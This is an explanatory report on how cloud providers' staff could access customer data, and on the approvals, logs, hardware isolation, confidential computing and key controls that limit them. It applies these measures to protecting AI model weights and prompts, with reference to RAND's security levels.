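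AWS customers use CloudTrail mainly to track what their own staff and programs do, but it also covers AWS's support staff, who work through a dedicated role in the customer's account. AWS says that all the calls they make through this role are visible in CloudTrail. Actions that one AWS service takes in another on the customer's behalf appear there too. AWS doesn't say whether a customer would see a session by an engineer who maintains S3, its main storage service. The AI developer should ask, because S3 is not among AWS's published examples of services that its operators can't enter.

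### Asking the customer before access

A log entry normally reaches the customer after access has begun. Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let the customer approve or reject access before it begins. Both supplement the provider's internal approvals.

Under Access Approval, Google sends an access request by email or to the customer's own software. The customer can approve it and choose when the access ends. If nobody answers, Google's staff get no access, and the request expires after 14 days at the latest. Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* explains that any Google employee whose reason and location match can use an approval until it expires. The approval also covers everything inside the approved resource, so approving access to a storage bucket gives access to every file in it.

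Microsoft offers Customer Lockbox for several products. Suppose the AI developer keeps its weights in Azure and its machines can no longer load them. Microsoft describes these steps:

1. An engineer at the developer opens a support ticket.
2. A Microsoft support engineer tries to fix the fault with standard tools and data that the service itself generates.
3. If that fails, she or a colleague who takes over the case asks for temporary permissions. Software checks what the request covers and how the engineer signed in, and someone at Microsoft may have to approve it.
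4. If the engineer needs direct access to the developer's data, Lockbox holds the request and emails the developer's approvers. For a single subscription, these are its owners and anyone with a special approver role. For the developer's whole directory of accounts, they are its global administrators.
5. An approver signs in to Azure, reads the request and can open the original ticket to see why Microsoft is asking.
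6. If the approver agrees, the Microsoft engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. If the approver refuses, or nobody answers within four days, she gets none.
7. Azure logs the request and the decision.

The time limits differ between products. Microsoft says that in Microsoft 365, a request expires after 12 hours and approved access lasts at most four hours. For Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps, it allows four days to answer and eight hours of access.

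The Microsoft 365 log also records what the engineer did after approval, though under the shared name "Microsoft Operator". The log entries that Microsoft lists for Azure cover only the request and the decision. To see what happened next, a customer has to turn on logging in the storage service or database itself.

AWS says its Support authorization feature lets customers reject access requests from AWS support staff and set alarms for new requests.

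### Access that customers can't see or refuse

Google's Access Transparency does not cover access by its standard automated systems, such as a program that regularly checks stored files for damage. Google says that no human can view or export what these systems handle, and that Access Transparency does cover employees who use an automated system to reach content indirectly. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* explains that the exemption depends on several people having reviewed the program's code. But a harmful update that gets past its reviewers would look like any other reviewed program, so it could copy the weights without creating an entry in the customer's log or asking for approval.

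Google overrides the customer's approval in an emergency, which it defines as an urgent threat to the integrity of its services or to any customer's services or content. It marks such accesses "auto-approved", so the customer can find them afterwards. Google disables automatic approval for two restricted offerings, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. At Microsoft, an emergency that needs urgent action outside standard procedures does not trigger a Lockbox request. The access may appear in the transparency logs, if the customer has them.

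Accidental exposure doesn't trigger a Lockbox request either. Microsoft's example is a network team that records traffic to diagnose a fault and happens to capture some customer data. Microsoft says such incidents rarely reveal meaningful amounts of data. That is plausible, and most network traffic is encrypted, but customers receive no notice, so they can't check the claim.

Some services aren't covered. Microsoft's June 2025 list for Lockbox included Azure's storage, virtual machines and hosted OpenAI models, but not Key Vault, which holds customers' keys. Google Cloud's *Supported services* includes Cloud Storage, Compute Engine (virtual machines) and Cloud TPU (accelerators) without exceptions, so an AI developer that rents machines and runs its own loader is covered. Vertex AI, Google's managed AI service, has an exception. Google Cloud says that Access Transparency does not log access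 when a customer uses its own container to serve a model it trained itself, which an AI company is quite likely to do.

Legal demands bypass the customer's approval at both Google and Microsoft. Google records access for a legal request as auto-approved, but leaves it out of Access Transparency if the law forbids telling the customer. Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox request for legal demands and leaves government requests out of its transparency logs.

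Google also omits two less serious kinds of access. One is access to names, such as those of buckets and virtual machines. The other is access that doesn't target a particular customer's data, such as an employee looking up the average record size in a database that many customers share. Microsoft's transparency logs also exclude work on data center hardware. Techzine's *Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty isn’t all it’s cracked up to be* notes that Microsoft did not explicitly promise in its announcement that the logs would include every access.

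### Finding a few bad sessions among a million

The provider has too many sessions for people to read every log, so software looks for unusual sessions. Google scans its logs for known signs of a threat and can respond automatically, for instance by revoking access. A security team separate from the engineers then works out whether the access was malicious, accidental or the result of a bug.

Malicious sessions are rare, so, as in screening, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At half an hour each, investigating them all would take about 500 hours. Investigators who have dismissed the first 100 alarms may also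 check later ones less carefully.

A detector that caught all 10 malicious sessions would hardly change this, since it would add one true alarm to the same 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarms helps much more. If the detector still caught nine malicious sessions but wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of honest ones, there would be about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in 12 would be real.

A second check can have the same effect. If software compared each flagged session with its support ticket and kept 90 percent of the true alarms but only 1 percent of the false ones, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. An insider who waits for a genuine ticket may still pass both checks.

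All these figures are invented. Google, Microsoft and AWS say they monitor for anomalies, but none of them appears to publish how many attacks its detectors catch or how many false alarms they raise. A customer could reasonably ask for both numbers, and for the share of alarms a person investigates.

Customers have an advantage in reviewing administrative sessions because each customer sees only those that touched its own data. If a million sessions were split equally among 100,000 customers, each would have ten to review. Customers also know which support tickets they opened, so they can often recognize a false reason for access faster than the provider's software can.

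### Setting up approvers, alerts and reviews

Customers first decide where to require approval, since it can slow repairs. Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may dramatically lengthen support response times, and its service guarantees don't cover disruption to the extent that the feature contributed to it. It advises against enabling the feature for projects that need high availability and rapid support. If the customer refuses a request, the fault may persist, as Microsoft notes about Lockbox for Microsoft 365.

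One compromise is to require approval only for some products. *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Google setting that gives staff access without approval but lets the customer revoke it later. Customers can also switch to full approval for critical periods, such as the week of a launch.

If the weights are worth more than a few hours of downtime, the AI developer should require approval for both the storage that holds them and the machines that serve the model. Using the audit-only setting for the serving machines would keep the public service easy to repair, but those machines hold the unencrypted weights in memory, so the developer would relax control where theft is easiest.

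Approvers must be available at all hours, especially for products where requests expire overnight. They should not be the people who opened the ticket, because those people want the fault fixed and will be inclined to approve access.

Azure's Lockbox ignores any role assigned or activated after it starts processing a request. If a company gives its own administrators just-in-time access, an owner who activates the role on receiving the email is therefore too late to approve that request. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, warns about this and about sending approvers so many requests that they stop paying attention. Companies can avoid the first problem by permanently assigning the narrow approver role to a few people, and reduce the second by putting the weights in a separate subscription. They can also add another address for the emails, but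 Microsoft notes that the recipient can't approve anything without the right role.

Before approving a request, an approver should confirm that a colleague opened the ticket, that the fault requires access to the data, and that the request covers no more than it needs to. With Google, the approver should also set an early expiry, because other Google employees can use the same approval.

The developer can set an alert for every access to its weights, since such access should be rare. Google's customers can build one from Access Transparency logs, and AWS customers can use CloudTrail to build one for access by support staff. Microsoft 365 has no built-in alert for approved requests, so administrators need a separate Microsoft product to create one. Azure's transparency logs are too slow for alerts because Microsoft emails them on the first Wednesday of each month, so an access just after one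 report could take five weeks to appear in the next.

A weekly review can then match each log entry to a support case. An entry needs an immediate explanation if it cites a case number the developer doesn't recognize, records an unexpected write or deletion, or shows access from a country the contract doesn't allow. Entries that Google labels as its own maintenance are harder to judge because Google doesn't share its internal ticket numbers, but the developer can still ask why anyone needed to access the weights. It should also ask the reason for every auto-approved access.

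If the answers aren't satisfactory, a Google customer with the audit-only setting can find the access in Access Approval and revoke it. Google must then ask the customer before anyone opens that resource again. The developer should also treat an unexplained read of its weights as possible theft, save its logs, and ask the provider to preserve the fuller record before it expires.

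## Designing systems that operators cannot read

Providers use approvals, escorts and logs to supervise the access that their systems make possible. They can also build machines that have no command for reading customers' data, so there is no such access to approve or supervise. AWS calls this zero operator access. It says that the operators of several services, including its virtual machine service, EC2, and its key management service, have no technical means of reaching customers' data, even if someone coerces them.

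Leaving a command out of a system is more reliable than forbidding staff to use it, because they can break a rule at any time but can't use the missing command unless someone changes the system. The customer therefore needs to know whether the provider built the system as described, and who could change it.

### How AWS removed the login

On a traditional host, engineers log in to an operating system that runs beside the hypervisor. AWS's Nitro servers, introduced in 2017, have no such operating system. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes what replaced it.

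Most of the work moved to Nitro Cards, small separate computers in the same enclosure as the server's main board. They have their own processors and software and handle networking, storage and commands from the control plane, while the main board runs customers' virtual machines. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the control plane. The cards also encrypt data on its way to storage. AWS says the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither its operators nor customers' programs can reach them.

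The Nitro Hypervisor, on the main board, starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory and processors among them, and assigns devices such as accelerators. It has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell in which an engineer could type commands. An intruder who took it over through a bug would find few tools and no direct way to send data out.

When the server starts, the Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The Controller also checks its own firmware. If that has changed, the Controller can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.

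According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor and the Controller only answer commands and never open a connection. Even the logs stay on the Controller until the control plane collects them. AWS treats any attempt by either component to make an outbound connection as a sign of a bug or a break-in.

Suppose a Nitro server running the AI developer's model develops a fault. An engineer can send it one of a fixed set of administrative commands, for example to stop a virtual machine. The Controller checks that she has permission, logs the command, carries it out and returns the result. None of these commands returns the contents of memory, and she cannot run any others.

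This makes some repairs harder. AWS says that when its operators can't diagnose a subtle fault with these commands, they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. Google instead kept full logins for a few teams and an emergency login for lockouts.

Nitro stops staff from reaching the weights by logging in to the host, but other paths remain. AWS's claim covers virtual machines and encrypted EBS volumes, which are virtual disks. It doesn't cover S3, a separate storage service where the developer may well keep the file. AWS can also use signed packages to replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware on a running server, almost without the customer noticing. This helps AWS fix security flaws, but someone could also use it to add the missing command.

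### What NCC Group reviewed in 2023

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its claims about Nitro. The findings appear in the French edition of the report, by Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. NCC concluded that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims:

1. No AWS employee can log in to a host.
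2. No administrative command can access customer content on a host.
3. No employee can access customer content on a host's local storage or on encrypted EBS volumes.
4. No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs all use of these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

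NCC also found no emergency procedure for bypassing these protections. Operators receive short-lived credentials, and quotas limit how many machines they can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could cause only about as much disruption as a small hardware failure. That might take down a few of the AI developer's machines without letting the operator steal its model.

For the review, NCC's consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents that AWS kept on its own system. They did not examine the implementation in depth or run any tests. NCC also did not evaluate the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the software on them, EC2's wider control services or the physical security of data centers. NCC says it can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it, or confirm that AWS built the system as designed.

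In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC's finding of "no gaps" with its important qualifier, "As a matter of design". The review is good evidence that the design is coherent and includes no login. It is weak evidence about the machines in AWS's data centers, because NCC would probably not have noticed anything the engineers left out.

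The seventh claim needs the most evidence because it concerns software updates. NCC judged that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious developer from adding unauthorized functions, and noted that everyone involved had an incentive to prevent this. Those incentives are a reason to trust most employees, but they offer little assurance about an insider who has been bribed or threatened.

NCC's findings describe the system as AWS presented it at the time of the review. They give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to.

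### What the Nitro Isolation Engine proofs establish

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the hypervisor. It moved the code that isolates virtual machines into a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs on all machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines run and where, but can no longer access them directly. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's virtual machine, and the engine checks each request.

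AWS's engineers then applied formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. Unlike tests, which try only some of the situations a program could face, a proof covers every situation in the mathematical model. The engineers used a proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, to verify about 330,000 lines of models and proofs.

The proofs show that the verified code behaves as specified and is free of runtime errors and unsafe memory use. They also show that no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. To define "cannot read", the engineers used a property called noninterference. Take two possible states of a server, *s* and *t*, that differ only in private data, such as one number in the AI developer's weights. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer can't tell them apart. The engineers then have to prove, for every step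 the engine can take:

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

A step reveals nothing if an observer who couldn't tell the states apart before it still can't afterward. A step that set a public value to 1 only when the secret number was positive would break this rule. The rule allows exceptions for information a virtual machine is permitted to release.

The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives a narrower list of what has been verified. The list includes the core commands for managing virtual machines, power management and some memory-fault handling. The engineers still have to verify the management of PCI devices, a category that includes most accelerators. An AI developer should ask whether its accelerator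 machines use the engine and whether the proofs cover how accelerators connect to those machines.

All the proofs also rest on assumptions. Saidi names two in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*: that the hardware works correctly, and that so does the compiler, which turns source code into a program. A flaw in the processor could therefore expose data without contradicting any proof. A proof about one program also cannot stop AWS from installing a different one. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let outsiders see code that NCC did not examine.

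### How confidential computing excludes the hypervisor

Nitro customers still have to trust AWS's hypervisor. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need by having the processor protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never receive. It also controls who may change that memory. AMD's processors, for example, keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block. An engineer who logged in to such a host should see only encrypted data, though she could still shut the virtual machine down.

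An AI model's weights are in the accelerator's memory most of the time, so protecting the processor's memory isn't enough. Nvidia therefore offers a confidential mode for its accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the mode encrypts the connection between processor and accelerator, and the links between accelerators in the same server.

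The customer can't see any of this from outside, and the provider's hypervisor starts the virtual machine, so an insider might start an altered one. Attestation is how the customer checks. For the AI developer's weights, it could work like this:

1. The developer builds a disk image that contains its loader and calculates the image's hash, called its measurement. It adds the measurement to an approved list. It stores the weights encrypted, and keeps the key in a key service that enforces the list.
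2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine from the image. The processor measures the software as it loads.
3. The accelerator starts in confidential mode and signs a report of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report before it trusts the accelerator with any data.
4. The loader creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for the weights' key. The key service replies with a random number.
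5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its firmware version, the random number and the loader's public key.
6. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement is on the approved list. It checks the accelerator's report too. The random number prevents an insider from reusing an old report.
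7. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key. Only the loader can decrypt it, because the private key never leaves protected memory.
8. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator over the encrypted connection.

If an insider replaces the loader with one that saves an extra copy of the weights, the measurement changes and the key service won't release the key. But attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show whether that software is secure. If the approved loader has a bug that writes the weights to a log, every check will still pass.

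AWS offers attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a customer's virtual machine. Since 2025 it has also offered attestation for whole virtual machines. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* explains that the AWS key service can check an enclave's attestation report. Enclaves help protect data from the customer's own administrators. They do less to reduce the need to trust AWS, because AWS makes the hardware, signs the report and, in this arrangement, runs the key service.

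A valid attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could silently divert such a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. A customer who needs the weights to stay in a particular building should therefore not rely on attestation alone.

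### Who controls the key

Attestation doesn't protect most stored data. The provider's storage service decrypts it, and the customer's choice of key determines how much control they have over decryption.

| Key | Who can decrypt | When | If someone withholds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider's storage service | Whenever it receives a request it accepts as valid | The customer has no separate key to withhold |
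| Customer-managed | The provider's services that the customer's key policy allows | Until the customer disables the key or changes the policy | Nobody can read the stored data, including the customer; if the customer destroys the key, the loss is permanent |
| External | The provider's services, after a key system outside the provider agrees | Each time a service needs the external key | New reads and restarts fail, even if the cause is only a fault in the customer's key system |

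A customer-managed key is weak protection if an insider can act as the storage service. AWS tries to prevent this by requiring proof that the customer authorized the operation before one service can use the customer's key on behalf of another. AWS says it has no "super-user key" that bypasses this requirement. If so, an insider would have to wait for a genuine request and alter the storage service to copy the weights while handling it.

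An external key lets the customer refuse requests and keep a record of them that the provider can't edit. But the key system usually returns a data key, which the provider's service uses to decrypt the file. The decrypted data is then in the provider's memory, where the external key no longer protects it. Refusing requests may not stop a running machine, since it may already hold the data key it needs. A developer that suspects theft should therefore shut the machines down as well as refuse new requests.

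The main drawback is lower reliability. If the external key system fails during a busy period, the AI developer can't start new machines to serve its model. The developer therefore needs backup systems and staff who can repair them at any hour. If the developer loses its only copy of the key, the provider can't recover the data.

Google's Key Access Justifications adds a reason to each request to use a key, such as the customer's own access, customer-requested support, Google's system maintenance, Google's reviews for abuse, or legal demands from third parties. The customer writes a policy that determines which reasons to accept. The AI developer could allow its own access, refuse support and legal demands, and allow maintenance so that the storage service keeps working.

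Refusing a decryption request is more powerful than logging it because the refusal takes effect before anyone decrypts the data. However, Google's systems supply the reason for the request, and the customer can't independently check it. An insider who could make a theft look like routine maintenance would satisfy the policy.

The strongest arrangement combines an external key with attestation. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, and its own key service releases the key only to an approved loader running in protected memory. The provider's storage service never receives the key, so an insider who can act as that service gets only the encrypted file. The developer then relies mainly on the chip, where researchers have recently found the most serious problems.

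### Physical attacks on protected memory

Memory encryption often fails to protect data from someone with physical access to the server, as researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in October 2025. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device costing less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), placed between the processor and the memory to monitor the traffic between them. With it, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines.

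An attacker with stolen signing keys can sign a false report, which undermines the procedure for releasing a key to approved software. SecurityWeek notes that the researchers could also defeat Nvidia's confidential mode this way and run AI workloads without any protection. The reports would have looked valid to a customer checking them.

Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, also extracted secrets with a device attached to the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to a shared weakness. Until the key changes, these processors encrypt identical data at the same memory location to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can tell when a value repeats. Chip makers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor to fix this, so a software update can't fix machines already in use.

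A third attack, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026), followed in September 2026 and broke a different guarantee, called freshness. Their device makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data and accepts it as current. They used this to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD systems, and to forge attestation reports on Intel systems. Someone can install the device in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

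AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. These decisions are consistent with a trend among chip makers, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), toward confidential computing with very little slowdown but less resistance to physical attack. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about AI models, treats devices on the memory connection and swapped accelerators as out of scope.

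The position is defensible for attackers who have to break into a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* reasonably argues that machines in a provider's data center are harder to attack this way than machines elsewhere. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid trusting the provider, and these attacks mean they still have to trust its guards, cameras and technicians.

Technicians matter most here because they already have badges and routinely open servers and replace memory, so a colleague might see nothing odd in one handling a memory module. Ordinary memory is even easier to read this way, since its contents usually aren't encrypted. But customers may put more valuable data on a machine with confidential computing because they believe the hardware protects it.

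Separation of duties helps against an attack such as DDRop, which needs both a device on the memory and control of the server's software. A technician without a host login would need an accomplice who has one. Providers that let technicians log in for hardware tests should check that this doesn't give one person both kinds of access. Providers can also move confidential workloads off a server before anyone opens it, require two technicians for the repair, and have a third person inspect the memory before the server goes back into service.

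These measures don't help if the attacker works on a machine elsewhere. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its signing key, and use the key to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The customer's key service should therefore check that a report comes from a genuine chip in a machine the provider has registered. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related remedy, in which an organization endorses the machines it runs. The customer must then trust the provider again, in this case to vouch for its own hardware.

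### The trust that remains

Confidential computing also depends on the chip maker designing the processor correctly. Several recent attacks required only the kind of control over a host that a provider's engineer might have, with no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could read and change protected memory on AMD systems, or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* covers a separate AMD flaw that lets privileged software recover data belonging to protected virtual machines. These attacks are more worrying than the physical ones for a customer whose main fear is host login, because they defeat the protection against it.

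Chip makers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, and the attestation report then shows whether a machine has installed it. The report is unreliable if an attacker obtains the secret that its signature depends on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates how to extract that secret from AMD's Milan server processors using only software. An attacker who has it can sign reports that make a vulnerable machine appear up to date. Customers with valuable weights should exclude affected processors from their approved lists rather than rely on the reported version number.

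The chip maker also signs firmware, and the processor accepts whatever carries a valid signature. An insider at Intel, AMD or Nvidia who could sign a harmful version would be in much the same position as a release engineer at a cloud provider. The signature check can also fail. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline of such flaws, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure method to check microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

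AWS is both the cloud provider and the hardware maker for Nitro. It designs the cards through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, writes their firmware and signs the updates. Customers have fewer companies to trust, but no separate hardware maker can check AWS. When a provider relies on an Intel or AMD processor instead, a theft may need help from insiders at both companies, which is harder to arrange, though a flaw in the chip may let an insider at the provider act alone.

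Updates are the hardest part for customers to manage. Every change to the measured software produces a new measurement, and the AI developer has to decide whether to approve it. If the developer approves any version the provider has signed, it again relies on the provider's code review and release controls, and on the provider's ability to resist a government that orders a change. If the developer inspects each version itself, it needs people who can understand the code, and its machines may run with a known security flaw until the inspection is finished.

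## Protecting model weights and prompts from provider staff

Most cloud customers have valuable data spread across thousands of files, but an AI developer has most of its value in a few files of model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who copied the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture to use them, and he might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Because there are so few files, the developer can protect them with controls that would be too expensive or disruptive to apply to everything it stores.

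RAND cites two earlier leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy. Screening Mistral's own staff would not have prevented that leak.

Clusters of accelerators also break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators, and confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in most cases. Software restarted nearly all the jobs, but someone still had to replace the faulty parts. Requiring two people for every repair therefore takes more staff time here than on ordinary servers, and an insider has more genuine repairs to use as cover.

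### Where staff could reach the weights

The stored copy most likely to leak is one that nobody is monitoring. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that some weights are still on researchers' laptops. Encrypting the main copy with an external key doesn't protect an unencrypted copy that an engineer made to debug a slow download. RAND advises keeping weights in a few centrally managed places where staff can't simply make another copy.

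Loading the weights exposes them in host memory and also makes theft harder to notice. A busy service starts new machines all day, and each fetches a full copy, so one extra copy may look like growing demand. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve any copying of the full weights. They can approve a fixed number of copies, which investigators can compare with the number actually made.

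When a machine crashes, its software may save a copy of its memory, called a dump, so that engineers can find the fault. A dump from the AI developer's host could contain weights, prompts and keys, and it may end up in a debugging system that many more engineers can use. Microsoft at first concluded that a signing key stolen by hackers in an attack discovered in 2023 had leaked this way. It later said it had found no dump containing the key, though it still suspected the key had reached a debugging system.

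The developer can turn off memory dumps on its own virtual machines, or encrypt the dumps with a key that only it holds. It can't turn off dumps of the host, so it has to ask the provider what they contain and who can open them. Engineers can often study a fault by running the same software with random numbers in place of the weights.

A failed accelerator is a poor source of weights because its memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The server's local disk is a bigger risk, since a loader may save a copy of the weights there to make restarts faster. The developer should encrypt that copy, and the provider should destroy failed disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Replacement parts are also a risk, because a technician could install one with altered firmware.

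### When people read prompts

Companies may keep prompts for staff to read, because investigating abuse sometimes requires a person to look at what a user typed. If the AI developer runs its own service on rented machines, the developer's staff can do this and the cloud provider does not need the prompts. If the provider sells the model through its own AI service, the provider's staff may also read them.

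Providers differ in how they check prompts for abuse. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its hosted OpenAI models said the company could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this purpose. Employees could read flagged ones on secure workstations after a manager approved temporary access, and some customers could opt out. AWS said that abuse detection in Bedrock, its comparable service, was fully automated. Automation exposes fewer prompts to staff, but software may be worse than a person at distinguishing a biology student from someone planning an attack.

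AI developers also monitor use of their models on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes checking conversations after the fact wherever it offers its models, within its privacy and retention limits. Anthropic has since reconsidered how long it keeps data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name, identifies AI's growing usefulness for cyberattacks as a main influence on that decision.

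A company can greatly reduce what an insider could read by keeping fewer prompts. For illustration, suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, flags one in a thousand and keeps everything for 30 days. An insider with access to the store could read 30 million prompts. If the service kept only flagged prompts, the insider could read 30,000. But investigators couldn't then review the earlier unflagged messages of a user who later came under suspicion.

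Customers should also ask whether reviewers can search the store by name. A reviewer who can open only the flagged prompts assigned to her has much less opportunity to look up a competitor or a former partner.

### What RAND asks at each level

A RAND team interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attackers a system could probably resist. AI developers and standards writers have since used the scale.

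| Level | Attackers it should resist | Examples of measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of which account reached the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of the weights outside an isolated network; no permanent access; two approvals for sensitive code; extensive screening every six months |
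| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; at least a day's delay before changes to code that handles the weights; physical entry that no two people can arrange alone; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system; weights on an isolated network or in sealed hardware that can't output them |

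RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company that claims to meet SL2 is therefore claiming very little about how well it protects against its own staff.

At SL3, the aim is to let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. Removing the copy command is not enough. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request, which someone could run until they had copied every weight. RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

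RAND wrote these measures for AI developers, so a developer might count its own 20 people and overlook the provider's engineers who can log in to hosts. The count means little unless it includes both groups. RAND also recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights at SL3, which is hard to reconcile with a provider decrypting them in its own storage service.

Ordinary cloud service probably can't meet RAND's higher security levels (SLs). At SL3, RAND recommends machines the developer doesn't share with other organizations and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. At SL4, the developer needs at least a separate room for its hardware, and RAND suspects only a more specialized service could meet the storage requirements. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 currently impossible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

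### The 2026 draft for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turn part of RAND's highest security level, SL5, into additions to NIST's catalog of controls. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March draft, version 0.1, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

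One scheme sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at the higher tiers. Any operation on the weights needs two approvals, at least one from someone in the top tier. Only top-tier staff may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A technician from the accelerator's manufacturer would need a top-tier escort for every repair. At the failure rate Meta reported, that could mean several escorted repairs a day.

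The draft covers training, research and a developer's internal use of its models, all on a network with no outside connections. A developer that sells access to the same model needs a different arrangement for the copies it serves to the public. Thiergart and colleagues also do not settle whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that governments share unclassified information about how foreign states target AI companies' employees, and that companies develop their own systems similar to security clearances.

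### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

Because model weights are large, a limit on outbound data can greatly slow their theft. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes 2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying it takes 200 days, and a thief would have to avoid detection the whole time.

But he may not need all 2 TB. If each weight is 16 bits, he could round it to 4 bits and shrink the file to 500 GB. RAND notes that models rounded this way still perform decently. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which process any given word. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, which would leave 125 GB to steal. The table compares the 10 GB limit with examples from RAND.

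| Limit on outgoing data | All 2 TB | 4-bit version (500 GB) | A quarter of that (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the weights' size a year (one SL3 option) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

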